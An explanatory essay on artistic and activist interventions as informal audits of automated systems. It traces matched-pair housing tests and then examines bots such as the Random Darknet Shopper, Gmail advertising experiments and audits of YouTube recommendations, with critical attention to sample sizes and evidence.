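# Artistic and activist interventions as informal audits of automated systems

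## What counts as an informal audit of an automated system?

An algorithm audit tests what an automated system does. The auditor usually gives the system chosen inputs, records the outputs and looks for a pattern. Researchers, companies, hired auditors and regulators carry out formal audits, which have a stated method, a sample and a measure. An informal audit is a public test by people who have no mandate from the system's operator or a regulator, and no formal study design. Since the 1990s, many of these people have been artists and activists. They have tested bots, face recognition and the recommender systems that choose which posts, videos or products a person sees. Some have examined training datasets, the collections of examples used to train machine learning models.

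The audit method grew out of campaigns against racial discrimination in housing and jobs, not out of accountancy, and activists played a large part in it from the beginning.

### Matched pairs

A landlord who turns someone away because of race can say that the flat has gone, and a single applicant can't check this, but two applicants can. In 1966 the Campaign Against Racial Discrimination, a British pressure group, took thirty job offers at random from a Manchester newspaper and sent two young men to apply for each, one white and one not. The man who was not white always went first and had the better qualifications. He got the job about three times, according to an interview with a member of the campaign, *A West Indian Looks at Race Relations* (1967). The campaign also tested housing many times.

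An official study followed within months. Two public bodies, one of them the Race Relations Board, had asked the research institute Political and Economic Planning to measure discrimination in Britain. Its researchers interviewed immigrants, employers and landlords, then sent a white Englishman, a white foreigner and an applicant who was not white to apply for the same job or home. Including the white foreigner let them separate prejudice against colour from prejudice against foreigners. In June 1967 Lord Wade read the main finding to the House of Lords, that there was "substantial discrimination" in employment, housing and services such as motor insurance (Hansard, 1967).

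Volunteers also led early audits in the United States. Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021), in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, trace the audit study to the 1940s and 1950s, when civic groups worked with researchers to document discrimination that no statute yet prohibited. With no law to enforce, the groups had to rely on persuasion, and they needed facts to persuade people. In the best-known early audit, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) spent $1 million on a national test in 1977. Saltman (1979), in *Housing Discrimination*, calls it the culmination of seven years of auditing by local volunteer organisations.

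*Measuring Racial Discrimination in American Housing Markets* (Wienk, Reid and colleagues, 1979) describes the HUD audit, in which about 300 Black and 300 white testers looked for homes in 40 metropolitan areas. The organisers paired Black and white testers of the same sex who were as alike as possible in age, appearance, income and family size. The two testers visited the same agent in turn, asked for the same kind of home, and filled in separate forms straight afterwards without comparing notes. Pairs did this 3,264 times. For each pair of visits, the analysts recorded whether the agent had favoured the white tester, favoured the Black tester or treated the two alike. On an index of housing availability, the share of cases favouring the white tester exceeded the share favouring the Black tester by 27 percentage points for rentals and 15 for sales.

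The subtraction is needed because agents are inconsistent for many reasons. Rental agents volunteered more apartments to the white tester in 42% of visits, more to the Black tester in 18%, and the same number to both in the remaining 40%. Someone who sent out a single pair would have had nearly a one in five chance of finding the opposite of the overall pattern. Even a few dozen pairs give an uncertain estimate. In Akron, Ohio, 40 sales audits gave a net figure of 32%, and Wienk and colleagues could say only that the true level probably lay between 9% and 55%. Informal audits often have smaller samples than Akron's.

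### From landlords to algorithms

In *Auditing Algorithms*, Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) proposed testing internet platforms for discrimination, as housing testers had done with landlords. They credit the audit study to HUD's economists and omit the volunteer testers. Co-author Kevin Hamilton was a working artist who taught new media and painting.

Their opening example is SABRE, the flight reservation system that American Airlines built and rented to travel agents. Staff noticed that agents tended to pick the first flight on the screen, and the airline began putting its own flights there, even when they were longer and more expensive than the alternatives. When Congress asked about it, the airline's president said that the airline had built the system to get the extra sales. In 1984 a federal regulator ordered the operators of such systems to disclose their ranking criteria to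 anyone who asked.

No such rule covered Google or Facebook, so Sandvig and colleagues set out five ways of finding out what a platform does:

1. In a code audit, the researcher reads the program itself, as the SABRE rule allowed. Reading may not be enough. Reddit published much of its ranking code, and expert programmers still disagreed in public about what it did.
2. In a user survey, which they call a noninvasive user audit, people report or share what a platform has shown them. One later team combined a survey with a browser extension to look for partisan bias in Google's search results.
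3. In a scraping audit, a program sends a site repeated requests and copies the answers. A journalist at *The Atlantic* ran through Netflix's web addresses this way and found 76,897 micro-genres, among them "Visually-striking Foreign Nostalgic Dramas".
4. In a sock puppet audit, the researcher invents users. Two accounts might differ only in that one appears to belong to a poor person, and the researcher compares what the platform offers each.
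5. In a crowdsourced audit, real people do the testing. Researchers have paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to look for price discrimination on shopping sites.

The sock puppet audit is the method most like housing testing. Social scientists had already replaced live testers with fictitious applicants by sending employers equivalent résumés under names such as Emily and Lakisha, and sock puppet audits extend this approach to invented accounts. Because the researcher decides how the accounts differ, a difference in treatment points to a cause. Scraping and surveys lack that control. If poorer users report worse search results, the platform may be sorting people by income, or poorer users may be typing different searches.

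The target also changed. HUD's analysts wanted a rate for the whole market, so they had little interest in any particular landlord. An algorithm audit usually targets one named company, and Sandvig and colleagues expected that company to fight back. They thought the work would come to resemble investigative reporting more than a social survey.

Vecchione and colleagues complain that people now call almost any empirical study of an algorithm an audit, whereas in social science the term means a field experiment on discrimination. The complaint is fair, and it applies even more to art, because calling a gallery piece an audit can give it the authority of a field experiment with 3,264 matched visits.

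One good example may be enough to show that a system can do something, or to disprove a company's claim that its system never does it, but it is almost never enough to show that a system treats one group worse than another. Sandvig and colleagues are mostly discouraging about single tests, because one odd recommendation on YouTube might have any number of causes and matters only if it belongs to a widespread pattern. They make an exception for the economist Benjamin Edelman, who searched Google for health terms and found Google's own health service at the top every time. A handful of searches was good evidence in that case because the consistent result suggested a fixed rule, although Google had said publicly that it used none.

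### Tactical media

Artists came to testing machines by a different route, through tactical media. In 1993 a coalition of Dutch cultural groups held the Next 5 Minutes, an event in Amsterdam on "tactical television" that drew about three hundred people. By the next edition, in 1996, the organisers had widened the subject to tactical media, because people were doing similar work in every medium. This history comes from *Digital Resistance*, a book by Critical Art Ensemble, an American art collective that belonged to the movement and had mixed feelings about it being given a name.

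Tactical media are short-lived interventions in media systems that mix art and activism. In the manifesto *The ABC of Tactical Media*, Garcia and Lovink (1997) describe them as what happens when people who feel wronged or shut out by the wider culture get hold of cheap cameras, public-access television and the internet. They add that tactical media are "never impartial". They took the word "tactical" from the French theorist Michel de Certeau, who used "tactics" to mean the tricks by which the weak make use of what the strong have built.

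The organisers of the HUD audit would have strongly objected to that last remark. They had found in a Cincinnati pilot that testers who went over their forms together with a supervisor began to influence one another's reports, so they changed the procedure for the national audit. Tactical media practitioners, by contrast, take sides on principle and want the audience to take part.

Two of the working habits that Critical Art Ensemble list for the movement affect its value as a form of testing. Practitioners prize amateurs, who can pursue any finding because they have no grant or professional standing to protect. They also make work that is "ad hoc and self-terminating" and leaves little behind except memories, photographs and scripts. This may be a virtue in a performance, but it is a serious fault in a test, since nobody can check a result that left no record.

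The collective also argued, in an essay for the 1999 Next 5 Minutes festival, that activists who try to shift policy through the media will lose, because corporations own the press and can outspend anyone on public relations. They preferred to interfere with companies' information directly and in secret. Most artists who have tested automated systems since then have relied on publicity instead.

In *Tactical Media*, a scholarly study of this kind of art, Raley (2009) describes a politics of "disruption, intervention, and education". Of these, only education requires the audience to learn something true about the target. A work can disrupt a website without teaching anyone how the site works.

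In *Lures of Engagement*, the artist and scholar Dejan Grba (2022) uses the term "tactical AI art" for tactical media art that involves AI and criticises it. Artists often retrain an existing machine learning system on an unusual dataset and use it for a new purpose. Grba (2024), in *Computer vision in tactical artificial intelligence art*, says that critical intent distinguishes these works. Intent is a reasonable way to define a genre of art, but it does not guarantee that a work will reveal anything about the system it uses. Grba's own example is the *Zizi Project*, for which Jake Elwes retrained an image generator on about 1,000 portraits of drag performers. Grba objects that the project, though polished, never shows how inequalities of race, gender and class get into machine learning. Tactical AI art therefore overlaps with informal auditing, but not all of it counts as an audit.

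### Evocative audits and everyday audits

*Facing the Coded Gaze with Evocative Audits and Algorithmic Audits* (Buolamwini, 2022), an MIT doctoral thesis, introduced the evocative audit, a work that uses one person's experience to show how a system's failure harms people. It needs what Buolamwini calls a counter-demo, a demonstration that lets other people witness the failure. In the most famous one, Buolamwini sits before a face detection system that detects her face only when she puts on a white mask. Buolamwini argues that quantitative audits can prove that discrimination is systematic, but their figures do not show how it affects people and may not be enough to move those who could fix the system.

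Zuckerman, who supervised Buolamwini's thesis, acknowledges in *Hope and Joy* that an evocative audit has "an N of one" and is hard to generalise from. It was never meant to stand alone, and Buolamwini paired hers with Gender Shades, a quantitative audit of commercial systems.

Everyday algorithm auditing does not require an artist. In *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) use the term for ordinary users noticing, testing and discussing harmful behaviour in systems they already use. On the travel site Booking.com, for instance, users saw that the scores the site calculated for hotels did not match what they expected, and they worked together to find out why. In the typical case Shen and colleagues describe, someone notices a problem, others hear about it, they form guesses and test them, and in the best case the company fixes it. Unlike paid workers in a crowdsourced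 audit, who carry out tasks set by a researcher, these users decide for themselves what to try next.

| | Sample | Aim | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal audit | Cases that the auditor selects by a stated rule | To measure how often something happens and, where the design allows, why | Researchers, regulators, courts, the operator |
| Evocative audit | One person | To show what a failure costs | The general public, and people with the power to act |
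| Everyday audit | Whatever users run into and choose to share | To find out whether a problem is real and get it fixed | Other users, then the company |

The differences in audience have practical effects. HUD gave its audit folders to the Department of Justice, which had opened more than 100 investigations by the end of 1978. A white mask would probably be of little use to a prosecutor. But few people outside government read the HUD tables, while Buolamwini estimates that the two MIT works together reached more than a million people.

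Everyday audits have their own sampling problem. People post hotel scores that look wrong but not the ones that look right, so even a long thread of complaints doesn't reveal the error rate.

### Where the line falls

An informal audit must draw a response from a real system, or open up the data behind it, so that outsiders can see how the system behaves. Whether the maker calls the work art, research or a prank does not affect whether it qualifies, and neither does its political message.

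A painting about surveillance does not count as an informal audit, because no camera responds to it. The painter already knew or supposed whatever the viewer learns from it about surveillance. The painting may still be better art than any work that does count, and it may change how people feel about cameras.

A bot that buys goods counts as an informal audit. Suppose an artist writes a program that picks items at random from an online market, pays for them and has them delivered to a gallery. The evidence is what the artist does not control: which items the market lists, whether it accepts payment from a program, whether the parcel arrives and what it contains. The program's choices reveal nothing about anyone else's system, because the program is the artist's own.

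The hardest case is a new classifier trained on someone else's labels. A classifier is a program that learns to sort things into categories from examples people have already labelled. For ImageNet Roulette, Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen trained one on a widely used dataset that attached insulting words to photographs of people, then invited visitors to submit their own portraits. The resulting insults are good evidence about the dataset, because the artists did not write them. They do not show that any company's product would produce the same labels, since a company that trained on the same photographs might have removed the offensive categories or used the pictures for a different task. Such a work therefore counts as an informal audit of the dataset, but not of a deployed product.

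The distinction depends on whether a work borrows its labels from an existing system. For *Smile to Vote* (2017–2019), which Grba discusses, Alexander Peterhaensel built a voting booth whose software photographs visitors, compares their features with portraits of party members and candidates, and casts a vote on their behalf. The work sharply satirizes the idea that a face reveals a person's politics. But Peterhaensel invented the booth himself, and no election office or company was running such a system for it to test, so by this criterion the work, like the painting, is not an audit.

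## What did artists learn by building bots that shop, click and follow?

A bot is a program that does online what a person would otherwise do, such as clicking on an advertisement, following an account or buying something. Between 2005 and 2015, artists used bots on advertising, bookselling, social media and an illegal market, and the systems mostly did not block them. However, some of the most quotable claims about these projects are supported only by the artists' own accounts.

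### Clicks and books

The art duo UBERMORGEN.COM, with Alessandro Ludovico and Paolo Cirio, began *Google Will Eat Itself* in 2005. The artists filled a network of hidden websites with advertisements from AdSense, the programme through which Google pays website owners to show advertisements. Bots clicked on them, according to the digital art organisation Rhizome, and the clicks earned money from Google. The artists would use the money to buy Google shares and hand them to the public through a firm they had set up for the purpose, so that Google's own advertising payments would gradually fund the purchase of the company.

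In *Google Will Eat Itself*, UBERMORGEN.COM, Ludovico and Cirio (2006) reported in their newsletter that they owned 123 Google shares worth $47,276 by September 2006. Their pages had shown advertisements 5.4 million times and collected 126,336 clicks. According to a counter, it would take them 202 million years to own all of Google.

The counter's figure of 202 million years doesn't follow from the project's other numbers, though it was a good joke. The project was running by May 2005, so 123 shares means roughly 90 a year. At that rate, the artists would own almost 19 billion shares after 202 million years, worth about $7 trillion at the price in the newsletter. Google was worth a small fraction of that in 2006.

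The newsletter gives the total number of clicks Google paid for but not how many came from bots, which an advertiser would have wanted to know. Some may have been human, since Brucker-Cohen had introduced the project in *Google's Last Bite* by inviting readers to start clicking. In the short description that Willison (2009) quotes, the artists mention the hidden websites but not the bots. No outside source confirms the share purchases, and Rhizome says in its entry only that the money "could be used" for them. According to the artists, Google's legal representative sent them a friendly letter that praised the work and asked them to stop.

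The same group's *Amazon Noir* (2006) gave a clearer result. Amazon's Search Inside the Book let customers search a book for a phrase and read the passage around it, but not the whole book. According to P-DPA's *Amazon Noir*, Cirio wrote a program that searched for a phrase and then searched for the last words of the passage that came back, so each search returned text from slightly further into the book. The program then joined the passages into a PDF, which included scanning errors and misplaced text.

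According to Rhizome's *Amazon Noir*, copying a single book took 5,000 to 10,000 requests, and the group copied more than 3,000 books and released them on file-sharing networks. That implies at least 15 million requests in total. The program found books by searching for keywords, and Art and Electronic Media, a site on the history of technological art, calls the selection random.

One complete book is enough to show that limiting the text returned by each query does not limit the total someone can collect, and anyone with a printed copy can check the PDF against it. In *Thieves of the Invisible* (2006), which they posted to a mailing list, the artists wrote that everybody understood the whole book was there behind the preview. They had shown that a program could extract it through repeated queries.

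The story's ending is harder to check, though the account of the copying doesn't depend on it. The artists say that Amazon's French and American companies threatened to sue in July 2006, then bought the software on 30 October for an undisclosed sum, and that both sides signed a non-disclosure agreement. Rhizome and Art and Electronic Media both repeat this in nearly the same words. But the artists also said they had scripted the project as an "internet-movie", and a secret sale to Amazon suits a crime story so well that they may have invented it.

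### Followers and fembots

In 2014 the Dutch artist Constant Dullaart bought 2.5 million artificial followers for *High Retention, Slow Delivery*, a commission from the Jeu de Paume in Paris and an art centre in Dortmund. He didn't need to write a bot, because other people were already selling fake accounts. He divided the followers among selected active art-world accounts on Instagram so that each account had the same number of followers, according to *Constant Dullaart*, a page from Foam, the Amsterdam photography museum. This made obscure artists look as popular as famous ones. His target was what Jeu de Paume's *High Retention, Slow Delivery* (2014) describes as a system of appreciation "based on popularity over quality".

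The purchase showed that people could buy fake followers by the million and that Instagram accepted them, at least at first. The title reads like a seller's promise that the followers will arrive gradually and stay, which suggests that sellers expected Instagram to watch for sudden jumps. Measuring how well Instagram did this would require counting how many of the 2.5 million remained weeks or months later.

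Ashley Madison, a dating site for people seeking affairs, made its own fake accounts. In July and August 2015, a group called The Impact Team stole and published the site's customer data, source code and chief executive's emails. Journalists found in the leaked data that many of the site's "women" were bots built to draw men into conversations that cost money. Light (2016) then published an academic study of the bots, *The rise of speculative devices*.

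The Swiss art group !Mediengruppe Bitnik made its Ashley Madison works after the press had already reported the site's fake accounts. The group sorted the leaked bots by city and gave some of them bodies. For London in 2017, it built five of the 436 bots that had been active there, each with a name, an age and a location, according to Annka Kultys Gallery's *Are You Online Now*. The gallery puts the number of bots on the whole site at 75,000. San Francisco had 211 bots for 68,935 registered users, or one for every 327, according to The Glass Room's *Ashley Madison Angels at Work in San Francisco*. Worldcrunch's *Ashley Madison "Fembots" Star In Swiss Exhibition* quotes lines from a Swiss showing in which a bot says it is bored at work and a little shy, and wonders about a chat.

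Visitors probably learned more from standing in front of one of these works than from reading that a website had inflated its numbers. But the works' value as evidence depends on the hackers who took the data and the reporters who read it.

Bitnik's members, Carmen Weisskopf and Domagoj Smoljo, described a small test in a 2015 interview, Exposing the Invisible's *Anonymity*. Newspapers that charge people to read their archives often let Google's indexing bot read everything, because they want their articles to appear in searches. Weisskopf explained that anyone can set a browser to identify itself as that bot, and the archive may then open. The test resembles the matched pairs of the housing audits, because the visitor requests the same page twice and changes only the identity the browser gives.

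### The Random Darknet Shopper

Bitnik's best-known bot, the Random Darknet Shopper, bought items on Agora, a market on the darknet, the part of the internet that ordinary browsers and search engines do not reach. In the autumn of 2014, Weisskopf and Smoljo gave it $100 in bitcoin a week. Each week the program picked a random item within its budget, paid for it and gave the seller a delivery address. The Kunst Halle St. Gallen, a Swiss gallery, displayed the parcels in an exhibition that opened on 18 October.

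The artists wanted to make something they couldn't control and to learn how buyers and sellers who cannot identify each other come to trust each other. According to the security company Sophos, the bot bought counterfeit Diesel jeans, a baseball cap with a hidden camera, a Sprite can for hiding drugs or cash, a carton of Chesterfield cigarettes from Moldova, a platinum Visa card and a set of fire-brigade master keys. It also bought a scan of a Hungarian passport for $25 and ten ecstasy tablets for $48 (prices from The Daily Dot's *Drug-buying robot arrested in Switzerland*, 2015).

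The tablets came from a German seller and had the Twitter logo on them. They arrived vacuum-sealed in foil inside a DVD case. In a note that Next Nature quotes, the artists explained that the packaging was meant to make an X-ray show a DVD. The gallery displayed the tablets with everything else.

On 12 January 2015, the day after the exhibition closed, the St. Gallen public prosecutor's office seized the whole work, including the bot. The office said it wanted to destroy the drugs to keep them from endangering third parties. The timing is odd if the danger was to visitors, since the exhibition was already over. The artists called the seizure an unjustified interference with the freedom of art.

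Three months later the prosecutor returned everything except the ecstasy. The authorities had tested the tablets, found MDMA and destroyed them, according to the artists' statement in *Police release MDMA-buying online art bot without charge* (Gorton, 2015). *This robot bought ecstacy online and totally got away with it* (Wehner) gives the dose as 90 milligrams a tablet.

The prosecutor brought no charge. The reasons are public mainly because the artists quoted the order on their blog, and Vice and others took them from there. The prosecutor accepted that possessing the ecstasy was a "reasonable means for the purpose of sparking public debate" about the exhibition's questions, and judged that public interest in those questions outweighed the small risk the displayed drugs posed to other people. Thomas Hansjakob, speaking for the St. Gallen authorities, gave CNBC a more practical explanation,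 which The Washington Times (2015) repeats. He said the tablets were safe where they were and Bitnik never meant to sell or take them.

Accounts differ on how much trouble the artists thought they were in. Vice reports that they spent the three months expecting to be charged with drug possession. Gorton reports that they never seriously feared jail and thought the prosecutors were enjoying themselves.

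### One drug in twelve purchases

The artists were positive about how far the markets could be trusted. Smoljo said all twelve of their items arrived, and he credited the ratings and feedback systems that the markets had copied from Amazon and eBay. One seller who could not deliver a handbag refunded the bitcoin. Vice reported thirteen purchases, perhaps because it included the handbag.

All twelve orders arrived, but twelve is too few to establish how reliably the market delivers. The 95% confidence interval for the delivery rate runs from about 74% to 100%, so the result is compatible with a market in which one parcel in four never arrives.

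The range for drugs is even wider. If one of twelve random purchases was a drug, the obvious estimate for the share of drug listings is 1/12, or about 8%. A 95% interval excludes values of the true share, *p*, that would make this result surprising.

- The chance of drawing at least one drug in twelve purchases is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹². When *p* is 0.2%, that comes to about 2.5%. If drugs were any rarer, finding even one would be a surprise.
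- The chance of drawing no more than one is (1 − *p*)¹² + 12*p*(1 − *p*)¹¹. When *p* is 38%, that also comes to about 2.5%. If drugs were any more common, finding only one would be a surprise.

The interval for the share of listings that were drugs therefore runs from about 0.2% to 38%. The purchase proves that a program with a small budget could buy ecstasy and have it posted to a Swiss gallery, but it is very little evidence of how common such offers were.

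Even this range assumes that the bot was equally likely to pick any listing. There is some reason to doubt this, because Next Nature describes darknet markets as used mostly for trading drugs. If half of Agora's listings had been drugs, a bot making twelve equal-chance picks would have bought drugs once or not at all in only about one of every 315 attempts. Sales may have differed from listings, or the budget and the program's way of choosing may have favoured other goods, but we can't tell which from twelve parcels.

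Measuring the market takes a different method. *Darknet Market Archives (2013–2015)* collects repeated copies of the markets' pages and suggests using them to estimate each category's popularity, total daily sales and the operators' income. This kind of scraping audit needs no purchases, but it could not have shown that a parcel would reach St. Gallen or that the tablets in it were real.

The bot shopped again in late 2015 for an exhibition in London. Agora had shut down by then, so the artists switched to AlphaBay, where its first purchases were a fake Lacoste shirt from Thailand and two small devices for mining bitcoin, according to Naked Security's *Robot that was “busted” for buying drugs on the Dark Web*.

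### Who answers for a bot's purchase?

In *A Robot Really Committed A Crime*, the law professor Calo recalls raising this possibility with a panel at Berkeley the year before, prompted by a shopping bot that the artist Darius Kazemi was already running. If such a bot bought something that was illegal where it arrived, there might be a crime with no perpetrator, because criminal law commonly requires a guilty mind and the bot's owner "intended to surprise herself, not to purchase contraband".

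Bitnik's Smoljo told *The Guardian* that the artists owned the drugs and were responsible for everything the bot did, because they had run the code, and that the Swiss constitution protected art in the public interest. But Weisskopf, also of Bitnik, told Vice that they had never possessed the drugs. Techdirt's *Autonomous Bot Seized For Illegal Purchases* (2015) reports that Britain's National Crime Agency would say only that the question of liability was "very unusual" and that it would consider it case by case.

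The prosecutor found that the artists were justified in possessing and showing the drugs, and so did not need to decide who had bought them. In *AI Systems Under Criminal Law*, Lagioia and Sartor (2019) used the case as a legal exercise, varied the facts, and concluded that the answer depends mostly on what the people behind the bot knew or intended.

| The people behind the bot | Who answers for the crime |
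|---|---|
| Intend or expect it, and the bot has nothing like a mind | The people, who use the bot as a tool |
| Intend or expect it, and the bot can form intentions too | The people; the bot as well, but only if the law makes it a legal person |
| Do not intend it, but take an unreasonable risk | The people, if recklessness or negligence is enough for that offence |
| Plan one crime, and the bot commits another | The people, for the planned crime and for its probable consequences |
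| Neither intend it nor act recklessly | Nobody under criminal law, though the people may owe compensation |

The third row fits Bitnik best. The artists chose the market, supplied the money and the address, and put no limit on the kind of goods. Lagioia and Sartor call an unlawful outcome "highly probable" in a version of the case with those facts. Calo's puzzle is much less persuasive here, because somebody who orders a mystery parcel from a market known for drugs can hardly be surprised to receive a drug, even if they didn't know which one it would be. Calo would still be right about any offence that requires real intention, since carelessness would not be enough for a conviction.

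Lagioia and Sartor would close this gap by widening the definition of recklessness. A person who knows in general terms that a bot may break the law would then be criminally responsible for the particular crime it commits. Making owners pay damages would not work in a case like Bitnik's, because nobody lost money. Lagioia and Sartor also consider punishing the AI system itself, but call the idea "outlandish" for now.

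Abbott and Sarch (2019) open *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* with the same bot. They see a gap in criminal law only where a machine's conduct cannot be reduced to a person's actions. The Shopper is a poor example of this because it could not weigh one purchase against another, and its makers described it as autonomous but not intelligent.

The harder cases involve systems that choose their own means to a goal. Nerantzi and Sartor (2025), in *Crimes without criminals*, use the term "hard AI crime" for harm that no human planned or could have foreseen. An AI agent that was told to furnish a gallery cheaply and chose on its own to buy stolen goods would come much closer to a hard AI crime than a program picking at random from a market full of contraband.

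## What did invented users and volunteers' data show about recommendations and advertising?

The Random Darknet Shopper tested what a program could buy. Other artists and campaigners have tried to find out what companies show people, which is hard for outsiders to see because every viewer gets different advertisements and recommendations. Some used invented users, known as sock puppets, and others relied on data donation, in which volunteers hand over records of what a platform has shown them. Both methods turned up disturbing recommendations on YouTube. But researchers who looked at what real people watched found that recommendations led far fewer of them to extreme videos than the invented users' feeds had suggested.

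### A novel and a diary in Gmail

Until 2017, Google scanned the text of Gmail messages to choose the advertisements beside them. In 2012 Mimi Cabell and Jason Huff, whom Adweek describes as art students, tested this system with Bret Easton Ellis's *American Psycho*, a novel about a brand-obsessed investment banker who murders people. They emailed the novel page by page between two accounts and saved the advertisements. They then published a book that omits Ellis's text and prints 819 advertisements as footnotes on 408 nearly blank pages.

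Some of the matches were silly, and others were grotesque. Flender reports in *American Psycho. Reading an Algorithm in Reverse* that "Salmon au lait" on a restaurant menu brought up an ad for a French course. Beside the passage in which the narrator stabs a dog, Gmail showed ads for knives and a knife sharpener. Google's policy said only that it might block some ads beside an email about catastrophic news, so the book doesn't show that Google broke its policy, but it does show that any filter Google had didn't block the knife ads.

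The book cannot show why any particular advertisement appeared. Cabell and Huff placed each footnote by hand after the word they thought had triggered it, so the book mixes Google's output with the artists' guesses. A coupon for tooth-whitening strips turns up on 81 pages, a fifth of the book. The narrator's obsession with teeth might explain this, but the coupon offered whiter teeth "for the Holidays", and the manufacturer may simply have been buying a lot of advertising that season. Sending a different novel between the same accounts in the same week would have helped to tell these explanations apart.

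Flender's one good clue about causes was that four advertisements came from New England firms, although nothing in the text mentioned the region. The artists confirmed that they had been living there at the time, so Google was probably using their location as well as their words, a practice its advertising policy did not mention. Nobody can repeat the test now that Google has stopped scanning messages to target advertisements, and the book is one of the few records of how the system behaved.

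Erica Scourti used the same system on her own diary in *Life in AdWords*. According to Gayer (2016), she emailed herself an entry every day from March 2012 to January 2013 and read the keywords of the resulting advertisements to her webcam in a monotone. They ranged from tips on her love life to how to discover the existence of God. In *A Life in AdWords, Algorithms & Data Exhaust*, Garrett introduces an interview with Scourti by remarking that millions of people are unaware of the technology behind the services they use.

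Scourti's diary is a more realistic input than a novel about a murderer, and ten months is a long test. But the audience hears the keywords without the diary entries, so it can't judge how well they match. It's also impossible to tell whether Google was responding to that day's entry or to older messages in the account. Scourti could have checked by sending the same entry from a new account.

### Disturbing videos for children

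In November 2017 the artist and writer James Bridle published *Something Is Wrong On the Internet*, an essay about children's videos on YouTube. Nursery rhymes and cartoons drew billions of views there, and uploaders competed for those views by packing popular keywords into their titles. Bridle (2017) argued that this competition, much of it automated, was producing videos that frightened children, and that both the uploaders and YouTube's whole system of ranking and advertising were to blame.

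Bridle gathered evidence largely by searching for videos and watching them. Bridle searched for the nursery rhyme "finger family" in a private browser window, which should have kept earlier searches from affecting the results. A video of Disney characters with the wrong heads appeared high in the list. The first page of results for "peppa pig dentist" included an imitation cartoon in which the dentist more or less tortures the pig.

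A few searches can show that YouTube ranked such videos highly, but not how many people watched them. Bridle acknowledged this and pointed out that bots made and watched many of the videos. The channel behind the wrong-heads video had only 170 subscribers. Bridle went too far in the essay by writing that press stories and parents' complaints "utterly refuted" YouTube's assurance that bad results were rare. Complaints can't show how common a problem is, as with the hotel scores on Booking.com.

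Researchers later tried to measure the rate. *Disturbed YouTube for Kids* (2019) describes a classifier that recognised inappropriate videos aimed at toddlers with 84.3% accuracy, and concludes that young children who browse at random are "likely" to come across one. *Characterizing Abhorrent, Misinformative, and Mistargeted Content on YouTube* (2021) puts the chance at 3.5% for a toddler who starts from a suitable search result and follows ten recommendations. At that rate, a child who did this once a day would have about a two in three chance of coming across at least one such video within a month, if each day's chance were independent.

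YouTube acted soon after the essay appeared. In *5 ways we're toughening our approach to protect families on YouTube*, Wright announced that the company had closed more than 50 channels and removed thousands of videos in a week. Bridle can't take credit for all of this, because YouTube had announced in June that it would remove advertisements from videos showing family characters behaving violently or offensively, and Engadget (2017) reports that it was enforcing the rule by August. Bridle also acknowledges in the essay that *The New York Times* had covered the videos shortly before.

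YouTube was also planning to restrict the videos to adults. Business Insider's *Under fire for pointing kids to disturbing videos* reports that YouTube said it had been working on this policy for some time and that the policy was not a direct response to the press. YouTube had an obvious reason to say this, but the June rule makes it easier to believe. The essay and the *Times* may each have sped up the removals.

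### Clicking the first recommendation

Guillaume Chaslot, a former Google engineer, tested YouTube's recommendations and reported a few weeks after the 2016 US presidential election that more than 80% of the videos recommended on the eve of the vote had favoured Donald Trump, whether the starting search was "Trump" or "Clinton". According to The Markup (2022), this began years of analyses that found YouTube promoting conservative videos.

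Chaslot's project, AlgoTransparency, used a procedure that anyone could try by hand, which it describes as searching for a candidate's name and clicking the first recommended video six times in a row. A program did this many times from an account with no viewing history and averaged the results. The group published its code.

The finding was striking, but it lacked a baseline. If most of the popular election videos favoured Trump, a system that recommended videos only by popularity would also have recommended mostly pro-Trump videos. Using an account with no history also left out personalisation, which shapes much of what most viewers see.

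Chaslot later helped to turn the method into a formal audit. For *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos* (2020), Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid collected more than 8 million recommendations over 15 months. Every day, their program took the latest video from each of more than 1,000 news and information channels and recorded the first 20 recommendations beside it. A classifier then estimated from each recommended video's title, transcript, comments and other text whether it promoted a conspiracy theory. When the researchers checked the results by hand, they found that 78% of the videos the classifier flagged did promote one, and that it had flagged 86% of all the videos that did.

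At the end of 2018, conspiracy videos made up almost 10% of these recommendations. In January 2019 YouTube said it would recommend fewer of them, and by early June the share had briefly fallen to 3%. YouTube announced that people were spending 50% less time on such recommendations, and later raised the figure to 70%. Faddoul and colleagues found this mostly consistent with their own data. But when they gave more weight to recommendations beside popular videos, they found that the share had risen again and was only 40% lower than when YouTube announced the change.

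It is unclear whether Chaslot's earlier work caused the change. The timeline in AlgoTransparency's *Our impact* lists the group's publicity alongside YouTube's announcements. On 2 February 2018, *The Guardian* published an investigation based on the group's data, and Google announced labels giving context on conspiracy videos. Google must have prepared the labels before the article came out, although *The Guardian* had already been in touch with the company. The promise to recommend fewer conspiracy videos came almost a year later, when legislators and the public were also pressing YouTube. EU DisinfoLab's *The many faces fighting disinformation*, an admiring profile of Chaslot, says that the effect on platforms is harder to establish than the effect on public debate.

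### Six invented viewers

AlgoTransparency's test viewer had no viewing history, but the designer Tomo Kihara gave one to each of the six invented viewers in TheirTube, which opened in July 2020. Visitors could see what YouTube might recommend to a liberal, a conservative or a conspiracy theorist. Kihara based the characters on interviews with users who had been in similar "bubbles". According to the art organisation Ars Electronica, each account subscribed to the channels its interviewees had followed and watched videos from those channels.

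TheirTube is easy to understand, and the interviews make its characters less arbitrary than most sock puppets. However, Kihara created part of each bubble through the accounts' subscriptions. It is unsurprising if YouTube recommends conspiracy videos to an account that subscribes to conspiracy channels. Recommendations that went further than the subscriptions would be more revealing, but to detect them Kihara would have needed several accounts for each character, because two conservative accounts with identical histories might also see different videos.

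The Dutch public broadcaster NOS adapted TheirTube's code to study recommendations about the Dutch election. Kihara told Mozilla, the non-profit organisation behind the Firefox browser, that NOS had found YouTube recommending extreme views more than centrist ones. Mozilla had supported TheirTube with an award and was by then collecting evidence about YouTube from real viewers.

### What volunteers regretted

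Mozilla's RegretsReporter was a browser extension that let people report any YouTube video they wished they hadn't watched. Each report recorded how the person had reached the video and, if they agreed, up to five pages they had visited before it. The extension also counted the videos each volunteer watched, which made it possible to calculate reporting rates.

Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets* (2021) covers July 2020 to May 2021, when 37,380 people installed the extension and 1,662 of them, about 4%, sent 3,362 reports. The reported videos included election conspiracy theories, racist rants and a sexualised parody of *Toy Story*. YouTube had recommended 71% of them to the volunteers.

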